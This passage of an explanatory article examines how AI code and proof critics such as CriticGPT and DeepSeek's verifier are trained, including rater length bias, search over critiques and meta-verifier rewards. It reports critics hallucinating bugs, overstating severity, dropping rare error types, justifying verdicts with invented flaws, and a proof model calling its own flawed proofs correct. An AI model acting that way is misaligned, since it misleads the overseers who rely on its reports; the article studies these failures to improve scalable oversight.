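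The critiques did not help significantly. The published chart shows a small improvement, but it could easily be due to chance. People's accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder, so there was plenty of room for a good critic to help.

The researchers attribute this to an imbalance in compute. If ChatGPT solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, the pair contains the one success and a plausible failure. A critic based on a similar model then has a single attempt to find the error in the failed program, on a problem that the model itself usually gets wrong. The researchers did not seriously test whether giving the critic more compute would help.

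This explanation seems reasonable, but other differences from the main experiments could have contributed. The critic was an early version without the search for better critiques. The reviewers had less than half the time they usually spent on a review, and couldn't run a test case to check a claim. A critique of a planted bug such as the shared list in `make_rows` can point to one line, whereas a competition program may fail because its whole approach is too slow or ignores an unusual case. The result is therefore more a reason for caution about hard problems than evidence of how well the final CriticGPT works.

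Later research also suggests that model critics do worse on harder problems. *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025) used critics to choose among a model's own programs, and it attributes some weak results to the critics being worse at recognising correct solutions to medium and hard problems. No people took part in the study, so it doesn't show whether the critiques would have misled anyone.

Other studies have measured people's accuracy with AI help, though not with critics trained on ranked critiques. Wen and colleagues extended their exam experiments to answers by two sizes of Qwen, a Chinese language model, and found that reading the model's answers helped people far more than also reading its critiques. On hard mathematics questions, people working alone were right 43.8% of the time. Those who read two answers from the larger model were right 68.8% of the time, and those who also read two of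 its critiques, 70.3%. With the smaller model, the figures were 53.1% and 56.3%. On English questions, people were right 34.4% of the time alone, 59.4% with the smaller model's answers, and 67.2% with its answers and critiques.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found no overall benefit from two simple kinds of help. In one study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the other study, people researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

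Results were better for an assistant that helps people review requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that the assistant's help, which included citations, raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points across 204 paired cases, and that reviewers worked faster. It may be easier to check a legal requirement, such as whether the request matches the complaint, from a cited passage than to check an algorithm from a description of its flaw.

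Jain and colleagues tested this difference between evidence and argument. People judged whether sentences by Google's Gemini models were accurate, with help from an AI assistant that searched the web. The most relevant results come from 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. People without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, a significant improvement. Those who also saw the assistant's reasoning or verdict did not do significantly better than people without help.

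When the assistant's verdict was correct, people reached 71.3% without help, 79.3% with quotations alone, and 86% with the evidence, reasoning and verdict. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw all three did significantly worse than people without help, while quotations alone did no measurable harm. A CriticGPT critique is more like the reasoning and verdict than the quotations, because it asserts that a problem exists and usually gives no independent evidence. It might therefore help more if it came with a failing test case that the reader could run.

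When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with raters from the same pool, who had become better at the task with practice, the quotations no longer helped. Showing raters the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were working alone.

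## What the reward favours besides the known error

CriticGPT won most of its comparisons, but raters could prefer a critique for several reasons at once. A critic can earn a high score by naming the reference bug, but it can also raise its score by changing how many claims it makes, which kinds of error it reports, how serious it makes them sound and how thorough it looks.

### The number of claims

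Suppose that each claim in a critique has a 20% chance of naming the reference bug and a 15% chance of being spurious, meaning either false or too small to be useful. If the claims are independent, a critique with $n$ claims names the bug with probability $1 - 0.8^n$ and contains at least one spurious claim with probability $1 - 0.85^n$:

| Claims | Names the bug | Has at least one spurious claim |
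|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% |
| 6 | 74% | 62% |
| 10 | 89% | 80% |

A reward for bug inclusion alone would favour endless lists, because every extra claim is another chance to hit the bug. The overall rating pushes back, but the best length is very sensitive to how heavily raters weigh spurious claims. Suppose a critique earns one point for naming the bug and loses points for spurious claims. With the same chances as before, these numbers of claims give the highest average score:

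| Size of the penalty | One penalty per critique, however many spurious claims | One penalty for each spurious claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 17 claims | 5 claims |
| 1 point | 5 claims | 2 claims |
| 2 points | No claims | No claims |

If raters mind a spurious claim half as much as a missed bug, training could produce a critic that writes long lists, while if they mind it twice as much, the critic does best by writing nothing. A single penalty per critique matches the form's wording, but raters could still lower the overall rating for further spurious claims, so the true values probably lie between those in the two columns.

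A real critic would probably put its best guesses first, which would make long lists less attractive than they are here. McAleese and colleagues still found throughout the project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug. Models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more of the real ones, both inserted and detected.

The researchers compare this to the trade-off between precision (the share of a critic's claims that are real problems) and recall. The comparison is loose, because in the example 85% of claims are real at every length. A critique with six claims is therefore as precise as one with two, though much more likely to include a spurious claim. This means a critic can do better on the nitpick and hallucinated-bug items just by writing less, but to become more precise it has to get better at choosing which claims to make.

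### A more cautious critic

Reinforcement learning made the critic more cautious. The RL-only version of CriticGPT wrote fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than production ChatGPT, but it was sometimes less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues think this was partly because it gave up recall for much higher precision, and partly because it had a smaller training budget. It beat the ChatGPT baseline with similar training, which suggests that it had not just learned to write less.

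Raters liked the result. According to OpenAI, CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT on natural errors came partly from its having fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs.

On both test sets, critiques by models, including CriticGPT, still contained nitpicks and hallucinated bugs far more often than critiques by people. The researchers list the high absolute rate as a limitation. They plot the rates but don't give numbers.

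Length explains some of the gap. Reviewers without help made fewer comments, so they had fewer chances to make a spurious one. Comparing the share of comments that were spurious would be fairer, but the form did not record it.

The paper doesn't establish what made the critic cautious. The instruction to favour accuracy and concision is the obvious explanation, but the gold critiques may also have contributed. Raters wrote these short bug descriptions themselves and tended to overrate them, so a reward model could lower its loss by giving higher scores to short critiques about one or two serious bugs. Retraining the reward model without the gold critiques would show how much they contributed.

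### Errors that the critic stopped reporting

The reward also affected which errors the critic reported. The RL-only version stopped reporting types that were rare among the inserted bugs, though McAleese and colleagues don't say which types these were.

Suppose raters plant off-by-one errors in 20% of programs and unclosed files in 1%, while ChatGPT's own code contains both equally often. A correct comment about an unclosed file will almost never be about the planted bug, so the rater has no description to check it against and may dismiss it as a nitpick. Over many comparisons, such comments add little to a critique's score and sometimes lower it, so training makes them rarer even though they are correct.

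The researchers' choices may have strengthened this effect. For most of the project, their main measure was critique-bug inclusion on inserted bugs, so they would have tended to keep versions of the critic that were good at finding the kinds of error people plant.

A programmer is unlikely to notice such an omission, and may even take it as a sign that the code is fine.

### Overstated severity

One of the published samples shows a different problem. The task was to write a function that opens only files inside `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that similarly named directories would pass this check. For example, `/safedir_private/notes.txt` starts with the same characters. This is a real security hole, and the critique also suggested a fix.

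CriticGPT then made two weaker comments in similarly serious language. The first was that opening the file in read mode "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions", and the second was that printing an error message could expose sensitive details. It ended by writing that "these issues must be addressed", as if all three were equally urgent. In their caption, the researchers acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of these two issues. They say this happens occasionally but don't give a rate.

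The rating form had no item for exaggeration. The comment about the error message isn't clearly a hallucinated bug, because the code does print the error. It might be a nitpick, but its talk of security risks could persuade a rater otherwise, so exaggeration could help small complaints avoid the nitpick label. It is unknown whether training encouraged exaggeration, since ChatGPT may already have exaggerated as much. Comparing the wording of critiques before and after training would show whether it did.

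All three published samples also end with a remark that the issues above need fixing. These remarks don't identify any problem, so the reader gains nothing from them.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

The search in the main version of CriticGPT is a method that McAleese and colleagues call Force Sampling Beam Search. It produces longer critiques without retraining the critic, and relies on a special marker that opens each quoted passage in a critique. The search works like this:

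1. Add the opening marker, so that the critic has to quote a passage and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end marker from both, along with the last paragraph if it contains no quotation. Add the opening marker again to force another comment, and sample four continuations of each critique.
4. Keep the best two of these eight and continue in the same way until there have been four rounds. The first round produces four critiques and each of the others produces eight, which makes 28.
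5. From all 28, choose the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{reward score} + b \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

Here $b$ is a bonus for each quoted passage, which the developers set.

Forcing the critic to continue is risky because, if a program has only one bug, a critic that has already reported it must either add a trivial point or invent a problem. The reward model can guard against this by giving a low score to a critique with a bad addition. Critiques from every round are also candidates for the final choice, so a short one from the first round can still be chosen.

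The bonus determines how much a longer critique may lose in reward score and still win. Take one critique with a score of 1.0 and two quoted passages, and another with a score of 0.7 and five:

| Bonus per passage | Total with two passages | Total with five passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.70 |

The search picks the longer critique once the bonus exceeds 0.1. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap of 0.3 between the reward scores means that raters would prefer the shorter critique 57% of the time, so the search is then choosing the critique they would probably like less. Developers can use this to correct for raters who care too much about brevity, or for a reward model that scores it too highly.

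Because search picks the highest of 28 scores, it is likely to choose a critique that the reward model scores too highly. If confident wording raises a critique's score without making it more accurate, for example, search will tend to select confident wording. The benefits of search seem to have outweighed this problem, since it generally improved CriticGPT's results on both test sets, as it did ChatGPT's.

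### Choosing a point on the curve

The researchers tried four sizes of bonus. CriticGPT's chosen critiques averaged two, three, four and five quoted passages across the four sizes. In a search with the same reward model, ChatGPT's averaged four, five, six and seven. CriticGPT was still more concise even when the search forced it to continue.

Raters then compared the critiques of detected bugs. Across the four settings, CriticGPT's critiques became more comprehensive as the bonus increased, but also more likely to contain nitpicks or hallucinated bugs. Only people working with CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off.

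McAleese and colleagues could not determine which setting was best for people who rate ChatGPT's answers. Both missed bugs and hallucinated ones can lead to wrong ratings. Finding the best setting would have required training a separate chatbot for every point on the curve, which was too expensive. The search does let developers change the setting later without retraining the critic.

The best number of comments depends on how much time catching the bug saves. Suppose a programmer spends three minutes checking each comment, and each comment again has a 20% chance of naming the bug. If catching the bug saves 30 minutes, the fourth comment saves 3.1 minutes on average and is just worth reading, but the fifth saves only 2.5. If catching the bug saves five hours, the programmer should want 14 comments. This calculation leaves out the harm done when somebody believes a false comment. Including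 it would favour shorter critiques.

The balance changes again when no person reads the critique. In *OS-Themis* (2026), a critic judges whether an AI agent has completed a task in a graphical interface, and its verdict becomes the agent's reward. The paper argues from a simplified analysis that once the critic recognises enough successful runs, it is worth rejecting a few more of them to avoid accepting failed ones.

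Suppose that 30% of runs succeed. A lenient critic accepts 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, so 66% of the runs it accepts are real successes. A stricter critic accepts 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, which raises this share to 77%. The agent then learns from fewer but better examples. *OS-Themis* warns that too strict a critic makes learning slow and potentially unstable.

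This kind of strictness means accepting more false alarms to miss fewer errors, the opposite of what the ratings taught CriticGPT. The analysis concerns accept-or-reject verdicts, so it applies to written critiques only by analogy, but it suggests that a critic trained to please readers may be too cautious about flagging errors for automated training. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) still calls this trade-off the central tension in code review.

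### Length and apparent thoroughness

Style sways raters, so McAleese and colleagues warn that preference rates may overstate a model's performance. They did not measure this effect. The most relevant evidence comes from scientific peer review.

*Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 458 reviewers and senior reviewers from NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference. The researchers padded ten reviews without adding anything useful. They repeated the headings as sentences, copied the summary into other sections and pasted in the reviewed paper's abstract, which increased the average length from 268 to 755 words. Each participant saw either the original or the padded version of one review, without knowing that the study was about length.

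Padding reviews raised their average score from 3.73 to 4.29 out of 7. When different people rated the padded and original versions of a review, the padded version scored higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half. Padding also raised the scores for all four specific qualities that participants rated. The effect was largest for whether the review covered "all the required aspects", which is similar to the comprehensiveness item on CriticGPT's form. The padded version scored higher on this quality 71% of the time, although the padding covered nothing new.

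For comparison, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons on detected bugs, and model-written critiques in its training data were more than twice as long as human ones. Length alone probably doesn't explain that win rate, though in principle it could, because the raters had a known bug to look for and instructions to favour concise critiques. They also saw the critiques side by side, which should make empty repetition easier to notice. But the trial makes it hard to treat a win rate in the low sixties as proof of better content.

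Seeing two texts together doesn't remove the effect of length, according to *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Lawyers compared versions of legal work that a language model had written at three levels of quality. They preferred the better version in 67% of comparisons, but it was also the longer one in 99% of them. The researchers therefore ran a follow-up with the lengths reversed. If the excellent version had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, they generated a new weaker version of about 1,300 words.

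Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again with the new versions. Their preference for the excellent version fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues separate the effect of length, $L$, from that of everything else, $Q$, with a simple model:

$$50\% + Q + L = 70.3\%$$

$$50\% + Q - L = 43.7\%$$

This gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original lead. These figures are correct only if reversing the lengths changed nothing else, which is doubtful because a longer legal analysis may contain more useful material. The researchers don't claim to have measured a pure length bias. The lawyers spent a median of under two minutes on each comparison, and the researchers suggest that relying on cues such as length may partly explain that speed.

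These were ordinary legal tasks, so applying the result to critiques is an inference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes length bias as documented in reward models and possible in human raters, but it also concerns ordinary answers, so applying it to critiques is an inference too. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) found that longer critiques tended to score higher, although the judge was a language model.

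Length can also correlate with score without the grader favouring length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six language models graded exam answers. Within a single question, longer answers got higher scores, with typical rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But two groups of answer sheets, averaging about 230 and 520 characters per answer, had almost the same average scores, at 0.875 and 0.868. Longer answers to the same question scored higher because they covered more of the grading criteria.

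People rating critiques may similarly use length as a proxy for completeness. To judge completeness directly, a rater has to recognise what a complete critique would contain. The graders in that study had a list of criteria. CriticGPT raters had a description of the reference bug but no list of the program's other problems, so length could have influenced their ratings of comprehensiveness more than their ratings of critique-bug inclusion.

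#### Long lists of small problems

A critique can also look thorough by raising many specific but unimportant points. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) describes peer reviews with about 40 numbered weaknesses and 40 numbered questions, such as requests to report standard deviations or add another comparison. Only nine reviews in a large collection from the ICLR 2025 conference had at least 30 items in this style. Very short reviews were more often superficial than the rest, but some papers don't need a long review, and 16% of the very short reviews showed none of the faults the study looked for.

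Readers can often tell when a critique is thorough but badly prioritised. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, where each of 22,977 papers received one AI review alongside its human reviews. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they rated the AI reviews 0.48 points higher than the human reviews for thoroughness and 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors. They also agreed more strongly that the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues (by 0.38 points) and contained technical errors (by 0.22 points). In written comments, people complained about nitpicking and the extra work of reading such long reviews.

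The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from AI, so their opinions of AI may have influenced the scores. But the thoroughness was at least partly real, since the system caught 64% of the errors that Biswas and colleagues planted in published papers, compared with 43% for a language model given a single prompt.

These readers could rate a review high for thoroughness and low for focus. CriticGPT's reward model was trained only on overall ratings, which don't show that difference.

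#### Style as a shortcut for the reward model

A reward model can learn to favour a style even if raters don't. Cooper and colleagues point out that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong and written in a distinctive style, while critiques by language models are disproportionately weak. They suspect that a model could predict their ratings fairly well by recognising the style of a critique, without judging its arguments. They hid the source of each critique from raters, but it was often obvious when a language model had written one.

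The same shortcut would have the opposite effect in CriticGPT's training data. The raters' own critiques there were short, so a reward model that learned to recognise their style would favour brevity. Developers can test for such shortcuts by having people rewrite good critiques in the style of bad ones and vice versa, then checking whether the reward model still gives higher scores to those with better content.

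### Confident tone and favourable verdicts

The evidence on confident tone is weaker. No published experiment appears to change only how confident a critique sounds and measure the effect on its ratings. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) concerns ordinary answers, so its conclusion applies to critiques only by inference. The inference seems reasonable for obscure claims, because a rater who can't check whether a library is insecure has little besides the wording to judge by.

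Such an experiment is feasible. In the study of ordinary answers, people rated how certain a model sounded on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers sorted the ratings into weak, moderate and strong certainty. Individual annotators matched the agreed category between 79% and 93% of the time, depending on the language. Researchers could use the same categories to write a cautious and a confident version of each critique, including some critiques with hallucinated bugs, and show each rater one of the two versions.

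People may also prefer favourable critiques of their own work. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of reviews in which one recommended accepting a paper and the other recommended rejecting it. The reviews in each pair were similar in length and had similar ratings from people other than the paper's authors. The paper's authors scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average on the same seven-point scale, more than twice the effect of padding.

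This bias probably had little effect on CriticGPT, since its raters judged critiques of code written by ChatGPT rather than by themselves. But a developer might train a critic on ratings from the programmers whose code it reviews, because those ratings are easy to collect. A reward based on them could teach the critic to be lenient.

### When brevity deserves a reward

Some of the preferences described here are reasonable. Every nitpick or false claim in a critique takes up the reader's time and makes the important comment easier to overlook. A critique of `make_rows` that explains the shared list in two sentences is better than one that adds five paragraphs of advice about naming and documentation, even though both identify the bug. Raters who prefer the first are judging correctly, and a reward based only on caught bugs would score the two equally.

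A critique may be short because it leaves out only trivial points or because it leaves out a serious bug. Raters who know about just one bug can't reliably tell the difference, so they may reward both equally. Programs with several planted bugs would help, because the rater knows about all of them and scores each one separately. McAleese and colleagues collected such scores, but they don't report whether the critic's shorter critiques of those programs missed any of the planted bugs.

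## Scoring critiques by expert judgment instead of ranking them

Critics can also learn from experts who judge critiques one at a time against a written scale. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek give the fullest account of such training in describing *DeepSeekMath-V2*, their model that writes and criticises mathematical proofs. Expert judgment is useful here because a proof can reach a true conclusion through an invalid step, and a test suite can't catch that step when the proof is written in ordinary language.

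### A reward for the right verdict

The critic, which the researchers call a verifier, writes a critique of a proof and ends it with a score. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error or critical gap. To collect training data, the researchers had a language model write proofs for 17,503 math contest problems. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs on the same scale.

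At first, training rewarded the critic only for predicting the expert's score:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \left(1 - |s' - s|\right)$$

Here $s$ is the expert's score, $s'$ is the critic's verdict, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the critique has the required parts and 0 if it doesn't. A verdict of 0.5 on a proof that the expert scored 0 therefore received a reward of 0.5.

The reward in this formula does not depend on whether the flaws in the critique are real. The critic could give a bad proof the right low score, justify it with invented flaws, and still earn the full reward of 1.

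Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in models that compare two answers. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the set of advertisements that a human expert had preferred. The expert had made four points, including that the losing set broke a length limit and left out the product's name. o3 made three of these points, while o3-mini made none and praised the emoji in the winning set.

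### A score for the critique itself

Shao and colleagues therefore asked experts to score critiques as well as proofs. The main rules were:

- **0** if every flaw that the critique reports is invalid.
- **0.5** if some of the flaws are valid and others aren't. A critique also gets 0.5 if all its flaws are valid but it describes something inaccurately or gives a verdict that doesn't fit them.
- **1** if none of these faults applies. A critique that reports no flaws can get a 1 even when the proof has obvious errors.

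A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these scores from the problem, the proof and the critique. Its score became a third factor in the critic's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_{\text{score}}$ is the old reward for a correct verdict, $1 - |s' - s|$, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's score for the critique.

The function `make_rows` can show what the new factor changes, although DeepSeek's critic reads proofs rather than code. Suppose that an expert gives the function 0, because it doesn't do what the programmer asked for. Suppose also that the meta-verifier follows the rules exactly and accepts true quibbles as valid flaws:

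| Critique | Verdict | Old reward | Score for the critique | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries are the same list | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The function crashes when `n` is zero (false) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All entries are the same list, and the function crashes when `n` is zero | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No documentation, and `n` is a poor name | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No problems | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

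The critique that reports only the imaginary crash reaches the right verdict for an invented reason, so its reward falls from 1 to 0. The critic can't avoid this risk by reporting no flaws, because such a critique passes the meta-verifier but gets the verdict wrong.

The two critiques from the original dilemma now tie at 0.5. The scoring rules cover whether each flaw is valid but not how severe it is, so severity affects the reward only through the verdict.

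After training with the new reward, the average score of the critic's critiques on a validation set rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The critic still predicted the experts' scores for proofs as accurately as before. These results are consistent with the critic having stopped inventing flaws without becoming worse at recognising bad proofs.

However, the scores came from the meta-verifier, and the critic had been trained to raise them. Some of the improvement could come from invented flaws that sound more convincing. Expert scores for critiques from before and after the change would help settle this, but Shao and colleagues don't report any. The averages also include critiques that report no flaws, which will usually score 1, so the average for critiques that did report flaws probably started below 0.85.

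DeepSeek then used the critic to train a model that writes proofs. This model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the critic could easily find errors in them, so the researchers made it assess every proof it wrote and based 76% of its reward on the quality of the proof and 24% on the assessment. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A proof with a fatal error earns 0.24 if the model accurately describes the error, and nothing if the model claims the proof is correct.

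Using a lot of computing power per problem, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the meta-verifier. They show that the critic was useful for training. How much the meta-verifier contributed is unknown, because the researchers didn't report training a proof-writing model with the earlier critic.

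*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) uses the same kind of reward for a critic of images. A separate meta-verifier scores whether the critic's explanation identifies a real problem.

### Labels without experts

As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and experts needed longer to label them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling as follows:

1. The critic writes several independent critiques of a proof.
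2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports flaws several times. The critique counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. The researchers look at the critiques with the lowest verdict. If enough of them are valid, that verdict becomes the proof's label.
4. If no critique reports a valid flaw, the proof gets a 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the dataset.

In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. The researchers say quality checks showed that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figures.

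The method works because repeated attempts find more errors, and because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. But repetition doesn't help with a kind of error the critic never recognises. A proof with such an error gets a 1, which trains the critic to judge the proof correct. Experts could look for these cases by marking a random sample of the proofs that passed.

### An answer key for the meta-verifier

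DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to judge whether a reported flaw is real without a reference to check against. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this easier by giving their meta-verifier expert annotations of each proof's errors. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, a set of tests based on university-level proofs, experts with doctoral-level training read model-written proofs and recorded the first fatal error, any smaller errors before it, and an explanation of what was wrong.

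The meta-verifier is gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. It compares each critique with the expert's record instead of judging the proof again. For a proof with a fatal error, the rewards are roughly:

| Reward | Critique |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the proof, finds the first fatal error and all smaller errors before it, and makes no significant false claim |
| 0.75 | Rejects the proof and finds the first fatal error, but misses some smaller errors or adds a few minor false claims |
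| 0.5 | Rejects the proof but misses the first fatal error, or makes serious false claims |
| 0 | Accepts the proof |

The meta-verifier agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time when it was given the expert's record. This is good evidence that a language model can do this comparison, but not that it could do DeepSeek's harder task equally well.

A critique that rejects a bad proof for invented reasons still gets 0.5 under Kong and colleagues' reward, while DeepSeek's would be 0. But Kong and colleagues penalise missed errors more directly. If a proof has two fatal errors and a critique names only the second, DeepSeek's reward can still be 1, because the flaw is real and the verdict is right, while Kong and colleagues' would be 0.5.

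To find out whether rewarding the explanation helps, they trained one critic on verdicts alone and another with the four-level reward. They tested both on 94 proofs that they had held back from training:

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and explanation | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
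| Final system | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. Rewarding the explanation raised the critic's rejection rate for invalid proofs by 4.8 percentage points. If half of the 94 proofs were invalid, that is a difference of about two proofs, which could easily be chance. The table also covers only verdicts, so it can't show whether the explanations improved.

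The much larger improvement in the final system came from other changes. Kong and colleagues added expert annotations, bringing the total to about 2,000, and about 1,200 repaired proofs so that the critic would train on more correct ones. They also had the system write eight critiques of each proof and accept the proof only if it passed all eight.

Their tests of existing models are stronger evidence that explanations need checking. Across 11 models, the average score on invalid proofs was 12.3 points lower when the explanation counted toward the score than when only the verdict did.

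### Criteria from a small set of human critiques

Detailed expert records are expensive, so a developer may have them for only a fraction of the training data. *EnGRICH*, whose critic chooses between two answers, describes a way to make better use of a small set. Its training data contains 60,000 pairs of answers with the better answer labeled, and 12,000 of these pairs also have a critique by a person.

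During training, a helper called the MetaCritic judges the critic's reasons. One part of it writes a checklist of points that a good critique of the two answers should make. It first learns from checklists that another language model extracted from the human critiques, and can then write checklists for the other 48,000 pairs. The second part compares a critique with the checklist and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If there are $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the critique's score is

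$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

With three points matched, one missing and one incorrect, the score is $6/9$, or 67%. A critic that picks the better answer receives $1 + \lambda q$, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to the reasons. It receives 0 for picking the wrong answer and −1 for output in the wrong format.

An incorrect point lowers $q$ only if it concerns something on the checklist, so this reward does not penalize the critic for inventing a flaw unrelated to the listed points. The critic also earns at least 1 for a correct choice, however bad its reasons.

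The checklist still improved the critiques. For a critic based on Google's Gemma 3 12B, removing $q$ from the reward lowered F1 agreement with human critiques from 19.4 to 15.0 out of 100 and raised the share of correct choices with unreliable reasons from 17% to 26%. GPT-5.5 again did the judging.

The method also improved the choices, averaging 70.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4 for training that rewarded only format and correct choices. Results improved as the number of human critiques increased from zero to 12,000. Even the best F1, 19.4, is low, but two people comparing the same answers may also give different reasons, so it is hard to say how high a good critic should score.

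### Ranking and scoring compared

The four approaches ask people for different things and treat the same faults differently:

| | CriticGPT | DeepSeek's critic | Kong and colleagues | *EnGRICH* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Ranking of four critiques | Separate scores for proofs and critiques | Record of the errors in each proof | Choice between two answers, with written reasons for some |
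| Form of the reward | Prediction of one overall rating | Product | One of four levels | Correct choice plus a bonus |
| Right verdict, invented reasons | No separate verdict | 0 | 0.5 | At least 1 |
| Missed error | Counts if the rater notices it | Counts if it changes the verdict | Lowers the level | Lowers the bonus if it is on the checklist |

An absolute score, unlike a relative rating, can show that every critique is bad. The three newer critics all learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several critiques of the same input and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If every critique reports made-up flaws and scores 0, none beats the average, and the critic learns nothing from that group. A reward model fitted to rankings would usually still give one of these critiques a higher reward than the others.

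Ranking works better when all the critiques are good. DeepSeek's scale gives a 1 to every critique without a fault, so the critic can't learn from the scores to prefer a clear two-sentence explanation over a correct but rambling one. A rater who sees both can easily choose between them.

DeepSeek's reward also differs from an overall rating because it is a product, so a zero in any factor makes the whole reward zero. A rater giving an overall rating can forgive a false claim because the critique found the bug. If DeepSeek had averaged the verdict score and the critique score, a right verdict with invented flaws would still have earned 0.5. Wang and colleagues also use a product, in which a model earns nothing for a correct choice if its reasons match none of the human ones. Training with this reward raised the share of human reasons that their model gave from 25% to 37%.

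When the reward is a product, a mistake in one factor can cancel the others. If the meta-verifier fails to recognize that a subtle objection is correct and scores it 0, the critic gets no reward for the right verdict and learns to stop making such objections. An expert's record protects against this if the expert noticed the same error the critic pointed out.

A critique can be penalised for missing an error only if somebody knows the error is there. CriticGPT's raters knew about the bugs they had planted, while Kong and colleagues relied on experts to find the errors in proofs. These experts needed far more specialised training than raters who compare critiques of short Python programs. However, a record of the errors in one proof can be used to score any number of critiques of that proof, while a ranking covers only the critiques that the rater saw. This may explain how Kong and colleagues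 managed with about 2,000 annotations, when CriticGPT's raters compared critiques for about 13,000 programs.

None of these studies trained one critic on scores and another on rankings of the same critiques, so it is unclear which method would produce the better critic for the same money.

### Rewarding the corrected answer

To avoid the cost and uneven quality of human annotations, researchers can instead score a critique by the revisions it leads to. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, the answering model wrote five revisions based on each critique, and another language model compared each revision with the original answer. The critique's reward was the share of comparisons that its revisions won, with ties counted as half a win.

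In tests with a critic based on Meta's Llama 2 7B, the revisions beat the original answers in 81% of comparisons. When the same critic learned from preferences between critiques, the revisions won 72%. But those preferences came from a language model, so the result doesn't show that human preferences would have done worse.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* scores a critique by running unit tests on the revised program instead of using a model's opinion. On a set of hard competition problems, the answering model solved 7.9% without a critique, 11.8% after one round of critique and revision with the trained critic, and 15.2% after three rounds. One round with an untrained critic raised the figure only to 8.4%.

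These rewards still require a way to judge the correction. Unit tests can do this for code, but someone has to check a corrected proof as carefully as the original.

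## What deployed code reviewers show

Programmers who use an automated reviewer at work show what they think of its comments by changing their code, arguing or doing nothing. Trębacz and colleagues describe what OpenAI learned from the reviewer in its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes that a team checks before adding them to a shared codebase. It reviews every pull request at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

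Trębacz also co-wrote the CriticGPT paper, and her team writes that CriticGPT influenced its methods. The new reviewer was trained specifically for code review, but the team doesn't say that anyone ranked critiques for that training. The results are therefore evidence about which qualities programmers value in a critique, but they don't test CriticGPT's 2024 training method.

### Reading the whole repository

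Most earlier automated reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code, which is often too little to tell whether something is a bug. Suppose a pull request adds `make_rows`, the function that returns the same list `n` times, to a large project. The shared list causes a bug if other code appends to the rows, but it is harmless if other code only replaces whole rows, as in `rows[0] = [1, 2]`. A reviewer that can search the repository and run the code can find out which case applies instead of guessing from the two new lines.

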